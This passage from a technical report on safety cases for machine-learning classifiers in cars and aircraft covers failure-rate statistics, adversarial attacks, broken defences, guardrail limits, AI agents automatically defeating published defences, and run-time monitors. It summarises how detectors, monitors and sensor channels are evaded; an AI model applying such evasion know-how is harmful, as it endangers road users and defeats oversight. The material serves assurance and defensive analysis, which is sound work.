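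When Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system in stages, three remained very doubtful. The other nine were about 90% confident that it reached SIL 2 or better, but their average estimate of the failure rate was 1 in 100, on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. The average was this high because a few high estimates raise an average much more than low ones can reduce it. Assessors already allow for this informally, by treating a system that looks like SIL 2 as SIL 1. If the case rests mainly on the quality of the development process, *Confidence* suggests deducting at least two levels.

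A study for the nuclear industry, in which two of *Confidence*'s authors took part, proposed that developers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their safety claims and should also make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The required confidence would depend on whether another round of testing or analysis was worth its cost, rather than on a conventional threshold of 95% or 99%. Regulators had not adopted the proposal when *Confidence* appeared in 2007.

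### Setting the target in public

Levy and Perl want an authority to announce the target before anyone tests the system. The authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the tests must cover. A system would pass only if the upper bound on its failure probability stayed within the limit. They compare this to a speed limit, which reflects the accident rate a society accepts in return for mobility. Layfield's recommendation is a precedent for making the target public.

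Announcing the target beforehand would prevent a common kind of cherry-picking. After 3,000 failure-free tests, a developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 2,500 at 70% confidence, 1 in 1,000 at 95%, or 1 in 430 at 99.9%, and advertise whichever sounds best. Levy and Perl's authority fixes only the failure probability and the disturbances, but it should also fix the confidence level, or developers could still choose whichever level is easiest to meet.

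Levy and Perl divide the limit for their emergency brake, one failure in a billion hours, among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They weight each condition by how often it occurs, and the weighted failure probabilities must not add up to more than the limit. Noise gets a weight of 1 because it is always present, but they give no weights for glare and scratches. If glare were present 1% of the time and scratches 0.1%, and each condition got a third of the limit, the permitted failure probabilities would be about 3 in 100 million for glare, 3 in 10 million for scratches and 3 in 10 billion for noise. A developer would then know where to concentrate the work.

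However, the budget leaves out some of the most obvious failures. The test disturbs only images that the classifier already gets right, so the calculation omits pedestrians whom the classifier misses in perfect conditions. The sum also omits combinations of disturbances. Low sun on a scratched lens, for example, may be far worse than either problem alone and would need its own term.

The limit of one in a billion per hour comes from aviation, and nothing about road traffic supports it. In the illustrative budget for the car, it would allow the classifier 1 failure in 10,000 encounters if the car has an independent radar and 1 in a million if it doesn't. Demonstrating the lower rate would take 4.6 million tests without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that many new uses of AI have neither an accident record nor a social consensus from which to derive a figure, so the public process would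 have to create that consensus. Aviation's method began with an accident rate, so it may be unavailable where regulators most need a number.

The range of disturbances may also change after testing has begun. When the classifier's scores don't fit the normal curve that the method requires, Levy and Perl allow the range to be narrowed until they do, provided that the certificate flags what it no longer covers. This could exclude the conditions in which the brake behaves most erratically. To prevent this, an authority would have to treat a narrower range as a new application for a more limited use.

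The comparison with speed limits also fails because a police officer can check a car's speed in a second, but nobody can check a failure rate of one in a billion that quickly. And a driver who keeps to the limit has no duty to go slower, whereas under British safety law a company that meets the tolerability limit must still take further reasonably practicable precautions. If the only requirement were a pass mark, a developer whose brake had just passed would have no reason to fix a known fault, even if the repair were inexpensive. A published limit would work better alongside that duty than in place of it.

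## Does a confidence level hold against an attacker?

A brake can meet a published limit and still be easy to attack, because its test encounters come from the operational profile and an attacker's don't. Suppose the classifier fails in one encounter in a million, and the car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours. By chance alone, it will miss one pedestrian in a billion hours, which would satisfy even aviation's limit. But if someone discovers that the failures all involve a certain pattern on a coat, and can print that pattern, they can make the brake fail whenever they want, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

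After 460,000 tests without a failure, the developer can state with 99% confidence that q is below 1 in 100,000, and for this brake that is true under the operational profile. But if attackers stage one encounter in every 1,000, the failure probability rises to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the stated bound. A higher confidence level wouldn't have helped, because α accounts only for chance in which tests were drawn. Safety standards mostly leave this problem to others. For example, the draft aviation standard ED-324 excludes information security from its first issue.

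An attacker may not have to reproduce a rare encounter. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two nested spheres in a high-dimensional space. The networks classified most random points correctly, yet most of those points lay close to a misclassified one. For a given error rate, the paper proves an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error that holds for every network. On a sphere with 361,000 dimensions, one for each pixel of SMIRK's camera, errors that cover a millionth of the surface are on average no further away than about 0.8% of the radius. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion raises that limit only to 1%. Photographs don't fill a sphere, so these distances don't carry over to a real camera, but they show that errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every input.

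### Attempts, success and harm

A common way to estimate the risk from attackers is to multiply how often they try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) reports that several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect against terrorists use this formula. For a classifier, the harm can be expressed as the chance that a wrong answer hurts someone.

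These numbers are illustrative. Suppose printed patterns can make a camera-based braking system detect a pedestrian who isn't there, and each time a car passes such a pattern counts as one attempt. One attempt in five makes the car brake hard, and one in 20 of those stops causes an accident. The country's cars drive 18 billion hours a year and normally pass such patterns 1,800 times a year.

| What attackers do in the year | Attempts | Accidents | Accidents per billion hours |
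|---|---|---|---|
| The usual number of patterns | 1,800 | 18 | 1 |
| One more pattern, for one day, on a road with 5,000 cars a day | 6,800 | 68 | 4 |
| A hundred such patterns, for one day each | 501,800 | 5,018 | 279 |

One person with one pattern can cause more attempts in a day than normally occur nationwide in a year. If a hundred people do the same, the accident rate exceeds the car's risk budget for missed pedestrians, which is one accident per 10 million hours.

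Engineers can estimate the chance of success by driving past patterns on a test track, and the chance of harm from simulations and accident records. They can also count past attempts, and 1,800 attempts give the year's rate to within about 5%. But that margin assumes attempts occur independently and at a constant rate, as many component failures roughly do. Attackers read the news, copy each other and lose interest, so even a precise count of last year's attempts predicts next year's poorly.

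The chance of success also depends on when attackers choose to act. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance is high enough. Suppose a pattern fools the classifier 90% of the time in low sun and never otherwise, and the sun is low for a tenth of the day. A tester who drives past at random times will measure a success rate of 9%, but an attacker who waits for low sun will succeed 90% of the time. Attackers may also respond to the risk analysis itself. If they avoid the attacks that defenders rank as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong.

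Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve this, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A defender who knows only these figures expects B and protects only against B. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B would work will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. An attacker who can investigate both plans, and prefers A when both would work, will choose A 30% of the time, choose B 42% of the time and not attack in the remaining 28%. The defender can't know which of these figures apply without knowing what the attacker can find out.

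Brown and Cox therefore recommend the defence that limits the expected loss under the worst plausible set of attack probabilities. A cautious developer can go further and assume that someone will attempt an attack. The claim then becomes "an attack within the threat model succeeds with a probability of at most x". This needs no forecast of how often people will attack, but without one, nobody can compare the claim with a limit on failures per hour.

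### Defences that failed after publication

A claim about the success of one attempt still depends on whether the tester used the best attack, and researchers have a poor record of finding the best attack on their own defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed but did not prove robustness against attackers who know the whole network. Seven of them hid the information that standard attacks use, so those attacks failed even though the adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that the developers had set for attackers. Under these attacks, four of the defended classifiers got no images right.

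Researchers then began to expect testing with adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for one particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues defeated every defence and found that most added no robustness. They used existing techniques, which the developers had not applied thoroughly enough.

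Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't show that every published defence would fail. The ICLR figure of seven out of nine is a better estimate of the failure rate at the time, because Athalye and colleagues covered every qualifying paper at one conference. By 2025 researchers had bypassed more than 50 published defences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

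Evaluation has improved since. Public leaderboards now exclude defences that are hard to evaluate, such as those that rely on randomness. When stronger attacks lowered figures on RobustBench, the figures fell by two to eleven percentage points rather than to zero. But attack software can also have faults. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that these can invalidate any robustness claim based on the attack, and introduces a leaderboard that ranks attacks.

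A confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for the error from testing with a weak attack, which can be much larger. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about one percentage point, but stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of four of the defences at ICLR to zero.

Finding a better attack is also getting easier. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, defeated 13% of them. The final version of the paper reports 30% for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, and newer models probably do better. (Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training, although giving the early agents the attack paper didn't help them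 much.) A defence that survived expert testing in 2020 may therefore now face attackers who need much less expertise.

### Traffic-sign attacks on production cars

Laboratory results can also exaggerate the danger. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether three published attacks could hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four car models sold in the United States, all from best-selling brands and the 2023 and 2024 model years. They reproduced each attack with two publicly available sign detectors and tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

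Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. Three of the four car models remembered a sign after seeing it for one second. They still remembered it after a minute out of sight, and forgot it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it will hide the sign only 35% of the time.

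For false signs, memory has the opposite effect, because an attacker has to fool the car only once. An attack with a 10% chance of working at each of ten moments succeeds at least once 65% of the time. A pedestrian brake with the same kind of memory would miss fewer people but brake more often for pedestrians who aren't there.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it.

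The average also makes these results look more reassuring than they are. If an attack fails in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. An attacker also doesn't choose among the 30 combinations at random. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model, so the success rate of a well-chosen attack on that model was 100% in these tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them.

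The cars drove at 5 miles per hour in afternoon sun, and the attacks did not use the cars' own software. Attackers with more access might do better, but memory would limit them too. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, the success rates of some attacks with full access to the detector dropped to 6.6% or less, from roughly 50–90%.

### What a certificate rules out

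A valid certificate covers every alteration within its radius, including those nobody has thought of, so a better attack can't overturn it. But *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certificates may give users a false sense of security.

Their central argument is that a system can only certify the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration changes the classifier's label from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian", the altered image may receive a valid certificate for that label. A certificate therefore doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the image.

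That is correct, but the certificate still limits what the attacker can have done. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.5, every image within that distance gets the same answer, including the original if the attacker changed it by less than 0.5. An attack that changed the answer must therefore have altered the image by at least 0.5.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can use alterations that the certificate measures badly, such as a tiny change to every pixel or a slight rotation of the whole picture. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because certificates reveal where adversarial examples can't be, which would help an attacker search more efficiently.

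One reply is that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't make the system secure, because it permanently removes one class of attack. Cullen and colleagues accept this but expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other protections. Their worry is mostly about how developers present certificates. Developers can address much of it in a safety case by stating the radius, the distance measure and the share of images certified. The share matters especially because an attacker can wait for an image without a certificate.

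The confidence level of a randomized smoothing certificate holds against an attacker. It covers the random noise that the system adds after the attacker has altered the image, and the attacker can't choose that noise as long as it is unpredictable. Repeated attempts increase the risk, however. With α = 0.001, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. With α at one in a billion, that chance is at most one in a million. The confidence level from failure-free tests doesn't hold against an attacker, because it relies on a random choice of encounters, which the attacker can control.

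### Rating attacks by effort

When no certificate covers an attack, security engineers usually estimate how difficult it is to carry out. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, and ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, use similar factors: the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity for access, and equipment. An evaluator can score each factor and convert the total into a rating. An attack that an amateur can carry out in a day with ordinary tools is highly feasible, much more so than one that takes experts many months and requires confidential design documents.

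These ratings rank attacks by difficulty, but they don't measure how many people will try them. An attack's rating can also change suddenly, because an attack that may have taken great expertise to find takes very little to use once someone releases a tool for it.

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposes connecting difficulty with probability by measuring how much effort attackers spend before they succeed, just as reliability engineers measure how long a system runs before it fails. Time alone is unsuitable because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, and because some attacks, such as a bribe, take almost no time. A developer could then state the average effort needed for a breach, or the probability that the system withstands an attack of a given effort.

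Converting this into a breach rate per hour also requires knowing how much effort attackers will spend over time, which Littlewood and colleagues considered hard to find out and left aside. That effort over time is the same unstable quantity as the rate of attempts in the printed-pattern example.

Even the probability that an attacker succeeds with a given effort takes a lot of testing to measure. Suppose 20 independent teams of testers each spend four weeks attacking a classifier, and all fail. The developer can then state with 95% confidence that another such team would have less than a 14% chance of success. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 teams to try and fail, which is about 230 years of team time. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and are as capable as real attackers, but teams that have read the same papers will probably overlook the same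 attacks.

The effort that four weeks represents also varies between teams. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* describes effort as a mixture of education, skill, experience, resources, computing time and working hours. Littlewood and colleagues advised researchers to begin with systems with modest security requirements, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. For a safety-critical classifier, a developer can at best combine a difficulty rating with a conditional probability, such as "a team of this skill with four weeks of access has less than a 14% chance".

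### NIST's case for continuous monitoring

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev is a scientist, publicised this mathematical result in June 2026 under the heading of a move to "continuous-monitor-and-update" security. Guardrails are rules and filters meant to block forbidden prompts, the text instructions that people give to language models. The result therefore concerns chatbots and similar systems, not classifiers that process camera images.

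The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses statements of the form "every program that outputs this text is longer than n". For any n, this is true of infinitely many texts, because there are only finitely many programs of length n or less. But if a checker could prove such a statement for a large enough n, a program shorter than n could search through all possible proofs until it found one and then output the text, which would contradict the statement. Vassilev applies this argument to forbidden prompts and infers that some of them will evade any guardrail.

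That inference goes further than the argument supports. The unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to output a given prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. A filter that rejected every prompt would stop all the adversarial ones, although it would be useless. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a filter that is both useful and secure. It also doesn't affect image certificates, whose threat model defines exactly which alterations they cover.

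The record of broken defences is enough to justify monitoring, even without the theorem. Vassilev recommends that organisations employ "red teams" to look for new attacks before real attackers find them, update their defences continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have, which sets a target for the effort an attack requires but doesn't give a failure probability.

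For a car maker, monitoring mainly shortens the time during which a known attack works. If attempts continue at a steady rate, an update that blocks the attack after 10 days instead of 100 prevents 90% of the accidents it would otherwise cause in those 100 days.

But every update produces a new classifier, whose record of failure-free tests starts again at zero. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, the manufacturer needs another 46,000 encounters without a failure, or 46 million hours of driving at one encounter per 1,000 hours. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, could collect these in about eight weeks by running the new version in the background alongside the old one. During those weeks, the manufacturer has to either leave the cars open to the known attack or let them brake based on the output of a classifier that hasn't yet passed its tests.

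## Can the evidence reach the thresholds, and what do safety cases do when it cannot?

Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours is far harder to demonstrate than one failure in 10,000 encounters. Demonstrating it with 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years for a single unit running continuously. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would need about 15 years, and their software could not change during that time.

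### Testing, debugging and voting

Two papers from 1993 argue that cleverer testing cannot close this gap. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

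Fixing bugs during testing improves the software but does little to shorten the testing needed to show that it meets the target. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examine, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over six versions as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs before a system handling ten inputs a second met the target. Finding the last one would take 340,000 years, because a bug that rare almost never causes a failure.

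Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. The system's estimated average time to failure grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew 12-fold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size. This risk is greater for a classifier, since retraining it to recognise one kind of pedestrian can change how it classifies everything else.

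Engineers sometimes try to get round the problem by having several programs vote. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, fail independently and vote once a second, the majority is wrong about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli can only bound the chance of failure in an hour between zero and about 1%. Testing can't settle whether the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and a tester who concluded that the programs were independent would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about a thousand.

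There is also reason to expect joint failures because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, a second version is more likely to fail on it too. Two image classifiers that different teams trained on different photographs will probably both have trouble recognizing a person in a dark coat at night.

Littlewood and Strigini then calculate that, for an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, software that has run for t hours without a failure has a one-half chance of surviving another t hours. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of reaching 2,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of reaching a million. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a company's development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, similar reasoning gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success,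 assuming someone has already established that the first ten met their targets.

Butler and Finelli identify one kind of system to which their argument doesn't apply, a slow one that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their calculation gives 16 days instead of a million years. They put such systems outside the scope of their paper, but an emergency brake that a car needs only once in 1,000 hours resembles one. Running the 4.6 million simulated encounters needed to show that it meets the billion-hour limit would take about five days at a tenth of a second each. The remaining difficulty is to know the right answer in each encounter and to find 4.6 million independent ones that follow the operational profile, since a simulator contains only the coats, weather and behaviour that somebody put into it.

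### What driverless fleets have logged

Road traffic has a less strict benchmark than aviation. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure that death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

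*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates of billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is fair for small counts but has little effect on these figures. The 275 million miles comes from the formula for failure-free tests, which doesn't use the normal distribution, and Kalra and Paddock expect 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, enough for the approximation to work.

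These distances looked out of reach in 2016, when Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had logged about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week.

By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three is a small count, but even its upper 95% limit, about 7.8, would be 87% below the human figure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06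 for human drivers.

The 271 million miles still do not show that the RAND test is nearly complete. That test requires miles without a death, but Waymo reports fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. The RAND benchmark also covers all American roads, but Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Developers also change the software while the miles accumulate.

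The fleet's record is far too short to show that it meets the aviation limit. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. If a kind of failure never occurred in that time, we can say with 99% confidence that its rate is below one in 2.4 million hours, but the aviation limit is about 400 times stricter. At the present pace, the fleet would need more than 500 years to drive the remaining hours.

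A good overall safety record can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones had led California's regulators to intervene (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Freeway construction zones make up a small part of all driving, so a car can handle them badly and still have an excellent overall record. Attacks make up an even smaller part. However many miles a fleet drives, its record provides almost no evidence about an attack that nobody has yet tried on it.

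### Starting from a cautious belief

The classical formula counts only the tests, even though a developer usually knows something about the system before testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take account of that knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible value of q, which nobody can justify. The conservative version needs only one statement, such as "I am 80% sure that this brake fails in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters". Many starting distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after testing.

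Suppose the developer wants to claim that q is below 1 in 1,000, and every test succeeds. The worst distribution then puts all its probability on two values of q. The 80% lies at 1 in 10,000, the highest failure rate that the statement allows for it. The other 20% lies just above 1 in 1,000, because a brake that is only slightly too bad is the hardest to detect by testing.

Now let the brake pass 3,564 tests. A brake with a q of 1 in 10,000 does this 70% of the time, and one with a q of 1 in 1,000 does it 2.8% of the time. Multiplying by the starting beliefs gives

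0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 for the good brake
0.2 × 0.028 = 0.0057 for the bad one

The good brake accounts for 0.56 out of a total of 0.566, so the assessor can now be 99% sure that q is below 1 in 1,000. In general, if θ is the starting belief that q is at most q₀, and the developer wants to reach a belief of 1 − α that q is below q₁, the number of failure-free tests is

N ≈ ln[(1 − α)/α × (1 − θ)/θ] / (q₁ − q₀)

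| Belief beforehand that q is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests for 99% belief that q is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6,640 |
| 50% | 5,100 |
| 80% | 3,560 |
| 90% | 2,660 |
| Classical formula, no prior belief | 4,600 |

An assessor must start out more than about 61% sure to save any tests. Even then, the saving disappears when the claim is close to the starting belief. For example, an assessor who starts out 80% sure needs 32,000 tests to support a claim of 1 in 5,000, compared with 23,000 under the classical formula.

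Zhao and colleagues apply the method to RAND's death rate. If an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough instead of 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it takes 476 million.

The favourable case depends mostly on the 90% belief, which is bold because showing by driving alone that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues think the belief could come from a simple safety system without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. They also rely on it to justify assuming, as a first approximation, that the failure rate stays constant while the learned software keeps changing.

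For a classifier without that kind of support, there is no obvious source for a strong starting belief. A high certified accuracy might contribute to one, but it would first have to be translated into a statement about q on the road. The method also can't reduce doubt about whether the test encounters resemble real ones.

### Adding up robustness over the operational profile

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a model that combines measurements of local robustness into one estimate of the probability of misclassification per input.

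1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label.
2. Use data from operation to estimate how often an input falls into each cell.
3. Estimate what share of the inputs in each cell the classifier gets wrong, for instance by multilevel splitting.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

The model carries the uncertainty in both estimates through to the total, which therefore comes with a confidence level. Robustness here means agreement with the correct label, so a classifier that returns "no pedestrian" throughout a cell full of pedestrians scores zero.

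A toy version with three groups of cells shows what the weighting does. The numbers are illustrative.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Share misclassified | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000007 |
| Dusk | 25% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000025 |
| Night | 5% | 1 in 100 | 0.0005 |

The total is about 0.00053, or 1 failure in 1,900 encounters, and night driving contributes 94% of it. This breakdown shows the developer where to focus next, which a single test score wouldn't.

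Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested the model on artificial two-dimensional data and on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, and tested a later version on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They present the experiments as simplified case studies and call their solutions for realistic inputs preliminary. Realistic inputs are difficult because of the number of cells. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit has only two ranges of brightness, there are about 10^236 cells, so an assessor can examine only a sample and has to estimate the rest.

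The second step also limits the result. If none of 10,000 independent operational images shows a wheelchair user, the developer can say with 99% confidence only that wheelchair users appear in fewer than about 1 in 2,200 images. An estimate of q far below that level would depend on assumptions about scenes that are not in the data.

The model therefore does more to organise the evidence than to increase it. Although it is built from robustness measurements, it describes accidental failures, because its weights reflect how often inputs occur naturally and its third step measures a share of each cell rather than the cell's worst point.

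### Abstaining

If nobody can show that a classifier is good enough, engineers can change the system so that it relies less on the classifier. One way is to add a rule that rejects doubtful inputs instead of classifying them. If the classifier alone would fail in 1 of 100 encounters and the rule catches nine out of ten of those failures, the system acts on a wrong answer in 1 of 1,000 encounters.

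The value of this depends on what the system does after a rejection. A driverless car can slow down while it takes more pictures. A brake that assists a human driver doesn't have that option, and if it does nothing, the effect is the same as failing to detect the pedestrian. At ten images a second, a rule that wrongly rejects 1 image in 10,000 would also slow the driverless car unnecessarily three or four times an hour.

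Classifiers often give wrong answers with high scores, so the score is a poor basis for rejecting an input. The SMIRK pedestrian brake therefore uses a separate check, an autoencoder, which is a network trained to compress images and reproduce them. It reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so a large reproduction error suggests that the image doesn't resemble the training data.

This kind of check works better against accidents than against attackers, who can design an image to fool the classifier and the check together. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used such images to bypass all ten detection methods they examined. A system that acts only on certified answers is more robust. An attacker within the certified radius can do little more than force it to abstain, although that may be enough if the attacker wants to stop traffic.

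### A monitor with a safe fallback

In aircraft engineering, run-time assurance is a design in which a simple program monitors a complicated one during operation and switches to a safe alternative when it detects signs of a problem. In a car driven by learned software, the monitor could track the distance to the nearest radar echo and stop the car if that distance gets too short.

A simple monitor helps because, if engineers can verify it completely, they can use that evidence to estimate how likely it is to contain any fault at all, instead of how often it fails. Whether it contains a fault doesn't depend on which images the classifier later gets wrong. The system fails only if the classifier fails and the monitor is imperfect, so its failure probability is at most the product of those two probabilities. If the classifier has a q of 1 in 1,000 and the monitor is 99% likely to be perfect,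 that bound is 1 in 100,000, and supporting the classifier's figure takes only about 4,600 tests.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, "perfect" refers to the monitor's logic, so a flawless program still fails if heavy rain blocks its radar. Second, the 99% is an assessor's belief, and it can be multiplied in this way only if the doubts about the two parts are independent. If the same engineers wrote both specifications and forgot about cyclists, both parts fail for the same reason.

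Some monitors check the classifier's inputs instead of the car's behaviour. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, calls it an essential prerequisite that inputs fit the distribution identified during development. If they don't, a guarantee about performance on new data doesn't apply.

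An assessor has to count the monitor's own misses, though. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating any such assumption cautiously, by estimating how often it is false and supposing that the system fails every time it is. If the classifier fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters with familiar inputs, and an unfamiliar input slips past the monitor in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the estimated failure rate is about 1.1 in 1,000, and improving the classifier further would hardly reduce it.

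*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an American aviation research report from June 2026, assessed run-time assurance among other methods. It concludes that safety-critical aircraft systems with machine learning still need significant advances in assurance. A run-time monitor is easiest to design when a safe alternative always exists. An aircraft in flight can't stop, whereas a car usually can, although stopping on a freeway is risky.

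### Limited authority

Developers can also restrict what the classifier is allowed to do. Suppose one in 20 hard stops for a "ghost" pedestrian causes an accident, but only one in 200 gentle stops does. If the classifier can trigger only gentle braking on its own, there can be ten times as many ghosts for the same number of accidents. But gentle braking also saves fewer real pedestrians, so a designer could allow full braking only when the radar also detects something.

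In aviation, the limit applies to the whole function, as with the neural network that only recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. EASA doesn't let an applicant claim the same benefit merely by surrounding a powerful component with other equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the learned component doesn't get a lower assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. The FAA's roadmap instead proposes gathering experience where less is at stake, such as on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

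Littlewood and Strigini recommended in 1993 that if nobody can validate software beyond a modest level of reliability, engineers should design its surroundings so that this level is enough. Butler and Finelli saw a choice between lowering the reliability requirement and giving up on measuring reliability, and found neither option "very appealing".

### When one attack defeats both channels

All these calculations multiply the failure rates of separate layers, but an attacker may be able to defeat the layers at once. If someone builds an object to evade both the classifier and the radar, the chance that both miss it is the chance that the object works.

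*Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, a 2021 paper by Yulong Cao and colleagues, describes an attack on a driverless car's camera and laser scanner at once. The researchers optimised the shape of ordinary-looking objects so that both sensors' detectors would miss them, then 3D-printed the objects. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both detectors were neural networks, and an object's shape affects the input to each.

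The objection is correct that an estimate of how often two channels fail together by accident does not measure how hard it is to defeat them on purpose. A second channel can still make an attack harder. A printed pattern on a coat can hide a person from a camera, but ink doesn't change a radar echo, so the attacker needs a second method that works at the same moment. Two classifiers that share a camera offer much less protection, because both receive the same altered image, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

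A monitor with no learned component is harder to fool with an optimised shape, though an attacker may be able to interfere with its sensor directly. Limits on the classifier's authority are the most reliable protection. If the car's design makes it physically impossible for the classifier to command more than gentle braking, no image can make it brake the car harder, and the safety case needs no estimate of how often anyone will try.

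### What three real cases required
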